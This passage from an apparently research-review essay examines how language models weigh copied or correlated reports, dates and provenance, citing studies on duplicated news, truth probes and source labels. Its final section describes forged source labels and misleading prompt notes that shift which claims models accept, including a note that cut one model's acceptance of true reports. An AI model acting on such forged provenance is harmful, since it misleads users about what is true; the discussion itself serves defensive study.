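independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 posts are worth about 10. *Split the Labor* takes a similar approach: *Split the Labor* (2026) groups dependent sources into blocks and discounts the evidence within each block. Its version of the rule also counts silence as evidence when a source would have been expected to speak. This matters for Q's first post, because if Hillary Clinton had been arrested, practically every newspaper would have reported it. If the chance of their all missing a real arrest was one in a thousand, their silence subtracts about 6.9 from the log-odds. That easily outweighs one anonymous post, but not 1,000 copies mistakenly counted as independent.

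A thousand forum posts can also agree without anyone copying text. Suppose each user's hunch about a rumour is right 60 percent of the time, and everyone after the second user goes along with the first two if they agree. If the first two post that the rumour is true, the next 998 users do the same. The 1,000 posts are then only as informative as the first two, which have a combined likelihood ratio of (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25. Starting from even odds, the rumour has a 69 percent chance of being true. A model that tracked only how often people say something would give the rumour a probability close to 100 percent, and would be wrong in 31 percent of such cases. Removing duplicates from the training data wouldn't help much, since each user may have worded the rumour differently.

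### Do models count copies?

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with news reports in the prompt. They showed four models reports of false claims about invented people, so that the models had little but the reports to go on. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model accepted:

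| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

Three copies should count for about as much as one report. The two smaller models gave them far more weight, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected, accepting fewer claims than the 64 percent it had accepted based on a single report. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. The evidence for the true and false claims looked the same, so information about copying could not have helped a model tell them apart in this test.

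In a more realistic test, each false claim came with ten copies, while most true claims came with few or none. Software grouped the articles that appeared to be copies and showed the model only one from each group. With claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, this reduced the share of false claims phi4 accepted from around 60 percent to 9 percent, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. When the copies were reworded and padded with invented details, phi4 still accepted 34 percent of the false claims. Counting the groups without a model to judge the claims was unreliable, because software that catches 92 percent of copies still misses at least one of ten copies 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and each missed copy is counted as a new source.

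So information about common origins can make a model's judgements more accurate, at least when software applies it before the model sees the evidence. The results are less predictable when the model has to apply the information itself. Shao and colleagues gave newer models six reports from two sources, told them how reliable and how correlated the reports were, and compared their answers with the exact probabilities. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further help. An instruction to count each source only once made them less accurate, because they followed it perfectly and discarded good evidence. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

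Naming the source has smaller effects. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) gave models retrieved facts and added one kind of label at a time. Adding each fact's web address, extraction date and number of verifications lowered accuracy on a fact-checking test by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised the score on questions that require several steps by 0.049, but about 40 percent of that gain came from removing an unhelpful field.

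All these experiments supplied the information in the prompt. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of date and source information that a model learned in pretraining, for example by measuring the model's truthfulness with and without its internal representation of a claim's date and community. Training with web addresses comes closest, but it didn't reliably make models more truthful.

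### Old answers given as current

The simplest use of a date is to keep a model from giving an outdated answer as the current one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, then continued training on the same sentences with a new answer. The models switched to the new answer on open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they often accepted both the old and the new.

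Nothing in the new training text stated that the old answer had become wrong, and real news often doesn't either. For example, a report that a new governor has taken office may not name the previous one. Davidson and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly Billboard song chart. When given the wrong song for a chart position, the models were less likely to reject it if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

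If a model linked each answer to its period, it could treat the old and new answers as each true for its own period and give only the new one as current. It would also need to have a representation of the current date. Putting the date in the prompt may not be enough, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that this rarely changes the year implied by a model's verb tenses.

Explicit dates can help a lot. When Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled each fact with the period in which it was true, scores rose by 0.22 on one set of questions about changing facts. On a second set, which required reading passages about a series of events, scores were 0.045 lower than with the original passages. Splitting the passages into separate facts, before adding any dates, caused 0.035 of that drop, although they present the drop as a reversal.

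Giving a model the wrong kind of date can make its answers much less accurate. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and the date on which someone had supposedly downloaded it. In one example, the older version listed a hockey player's team as the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one as the Boston Bruins. The study then swapped the two download dates, which were one day apart, so that the older version's download date matched the date in the question. Across five open models, this lowered the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points. Telling the models to ignore download dates didn't solve the problem. The swap had only a small effect on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

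Web crawls record this kind of date, so adding crawl dates to documents could make smaller models less accurate. Even a correct circulation date may not show when a fact changed. If people stopped stating a fact as current in 2019, they may have just lost interest in it.

Dates can also keep later knowledge out of answers about the past. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate networks for different periods and switches off every network whose training text ended after the date of the question. This reduced errors that relied on later information by up to 15 percent.

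### Widely said or true

A model that represents who believes a claim might be able to distinguish "people on this forum say so" from "this is true". Truth probes don't necessarily make this distinction.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a reason why models would represent truth. In a collection of annotated news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The networks' activations came to separate the two cases linearly. But "correct" in this experiment meant only the answer that appeared most often in the training data. If real models learn truth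 in the same way, a truth probe would follow what most writers say, and for a rumour discussed on only one forum, those writers are all on that forum.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that its probes probably detect a mixture of objective truth and widely accepted belief. Pretraining doesn't steadily fix this mixing of truth and common belief. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and on common misconceptions. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true.

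Many claims on a forum are also ones that the model has no basis for judging. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three assumptions that make truth probes unreliable for such cases:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale, so every statement has to be more or less true.
- The researcher's labels match what the model has learned.
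- The last token of a statement carries the information about its truth.

To avoid the first and third, they trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", using every token of the statement, and calibrated the output to reflect uncertainty. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". In 16 open models, ordinary probes often classified these as true or false with high confidence, while the new probe did better and transferred better to other subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites. Pushing activations along the new probe's "true" direction changed the model's preference for correct words nearly three times as much as pushing them along the simplest probe's direction.

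But the "neither" probe may partly detect unfamiliar names. An untested rumour about Clinton contains only familiar names, so it would be a harder and more relevant case.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, then tested how much such a probe depends on its labels. They retrained only the probe, with the statements about invented things relabelled as true. This flipped 40.6 percent of its judgements about definitions of words, mostly from "true" to "not true", compared with 12.2 percent for medical statements and about 5 percent for the locations of cities. Relabelling familiar fiction, such as a statement that Gotham City is in New Jersey, had much less effect. The paper reports a maximum of 8.2 percent, although its own counts give 9.0 percent.

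Only the probe changed in these flips, not the models, so the boundary a probe draws can depend heavily on how researchers label claims the model has never seen. For example, a truth probe trained on forum rumours might turn out quite different if researchers labelled the unverified ones "false" instead of leaving them out.

There is some direct evidence that models separate "believed at the time" from "true". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares false statements that a historical figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction separating these two groups was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction for truth (cosine −0.003). This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because two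 unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The wording of the statements might also have helped to separate the groups.

Fine-tuning the model to play the historical figures barely affected the truth probe. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, beliefs from the figure's era rose by only 0.05. The political personas tested by Kozlowski and colleagues had a much larger effect, but that test used contested statements and activations taken just before the model's answer. A model may distinguish "true" from "believed by this character" on settled questions, such as whether the aether exists, but confuse them on questions people disagree about today.

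### Telling users where a claim comes from

A chatbot could also let its users judge whether a claim is true. It might warn them that the claim circulated mainly on /pol/ in late 2017 and that newspapers later rejected it. The model would then need to get the provenance right but wouldn't have to estimate how reliable /pol/ is.

The warning should describe the source that the answer depends on. In systems that retrieve documents, an answer can cite a passage that the model didn't use, a problem that *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines. A warning based on a search of the training data can likewise describe a source that the answer doesn't depend on.

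People seem to find such information useful when it is specific. In a user study described in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants reviewed answers with different kinds of supporting text or none. When the text was missing or insufficient, they often fell back on keyword searches. One participant complained that the passages from an ordinary retrieval system looked "more like a search result than provenance". The study is evidence about how people check answers, but it doesn't establish that a warning about a forum would make their beliefs more accurate.

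Assessing each source before the model combines them would probably work best. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models could detect fabricated statistics presented in isolation. But when the models combined several sources, they gave impossible confidence intervals the same weight as valid ones. The SMeL Test found a similar gap between how models rate sources and how they use them. A separate check could attach a warning that the final answer would otherwise leave out.

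### Objections to judging claims by their source

Established sources can be wrong. When Copernicus published his argument in 1543 that the Earth moves around the Sun, nearly every scholarly authority disagreed with him. A model trained on the scholarly books of the time would have rejected his correct claim if it had rated claims by the standing of their sources.

The rule for adding up reports answers part of this objection, because it applies to authorities too. Hundreds of books repeated Ptolemy's astronomy, but they shouldn't be counted as hundreds of independent confirmations. Arguments and observations also count as evidence, whoever presents them. But the rule can't make up for evidence that nobody has collected yet. Some of the strongest evidence against Ptolemy's system, such as Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus, came only in 1610. The best answer in 1543 would have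 been that most scholars rejected the idea, and that their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

Judging a claim by its community can also be unfair to people who hold a correct minority view. Suppose one in ten of a forum's medical claims is true. A model that rejected them all would be right 90 percent of the time, but it would reject every true claim, including a report of a side effect that patients noticed before doctors did. This is a good reason to treat the source only as a starting point. If the odds start at 1 to 9, and a study's result is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds rise to 20 to 9, or a 69 percent chance. Counting independent origins instead of posts should also help minorities, since it removes the advantage larger groups get from repetition.

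That doesn't remove all the unfairness. A true claim that nobody investigates will keep its low starting odds, and people may be less likely to investigate claims that chatbots dismiss. A model that infers a writer's community from their style could also penalise people who only write like its members.

The third difficulty is that people can forge source labels. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates that source. In tests by Metales and colleagues, attributing reports to Reuters, AP and the BBC didn't make the four models more likely to accept false claims, and neither did a false note that copies were independent. But when three reports differed in wording, a note calling them rewrites of one story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100 to 36 percent. A forger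 might therefore find it easier to discredit a true story than to promote a false one, at least with that model.

Labels that a developer's own crawler records are harder to forge than labels in a prompt, because the forger would have to publish on the site itself. A model that infers provenance from the text needs no label, but someone could imitate a community's style. Neither approach protects against separate outlets that agree to publish the same false claim in their own words. Metales and colleagues leave that problem unsolved, because such reports contain no copying to detect.
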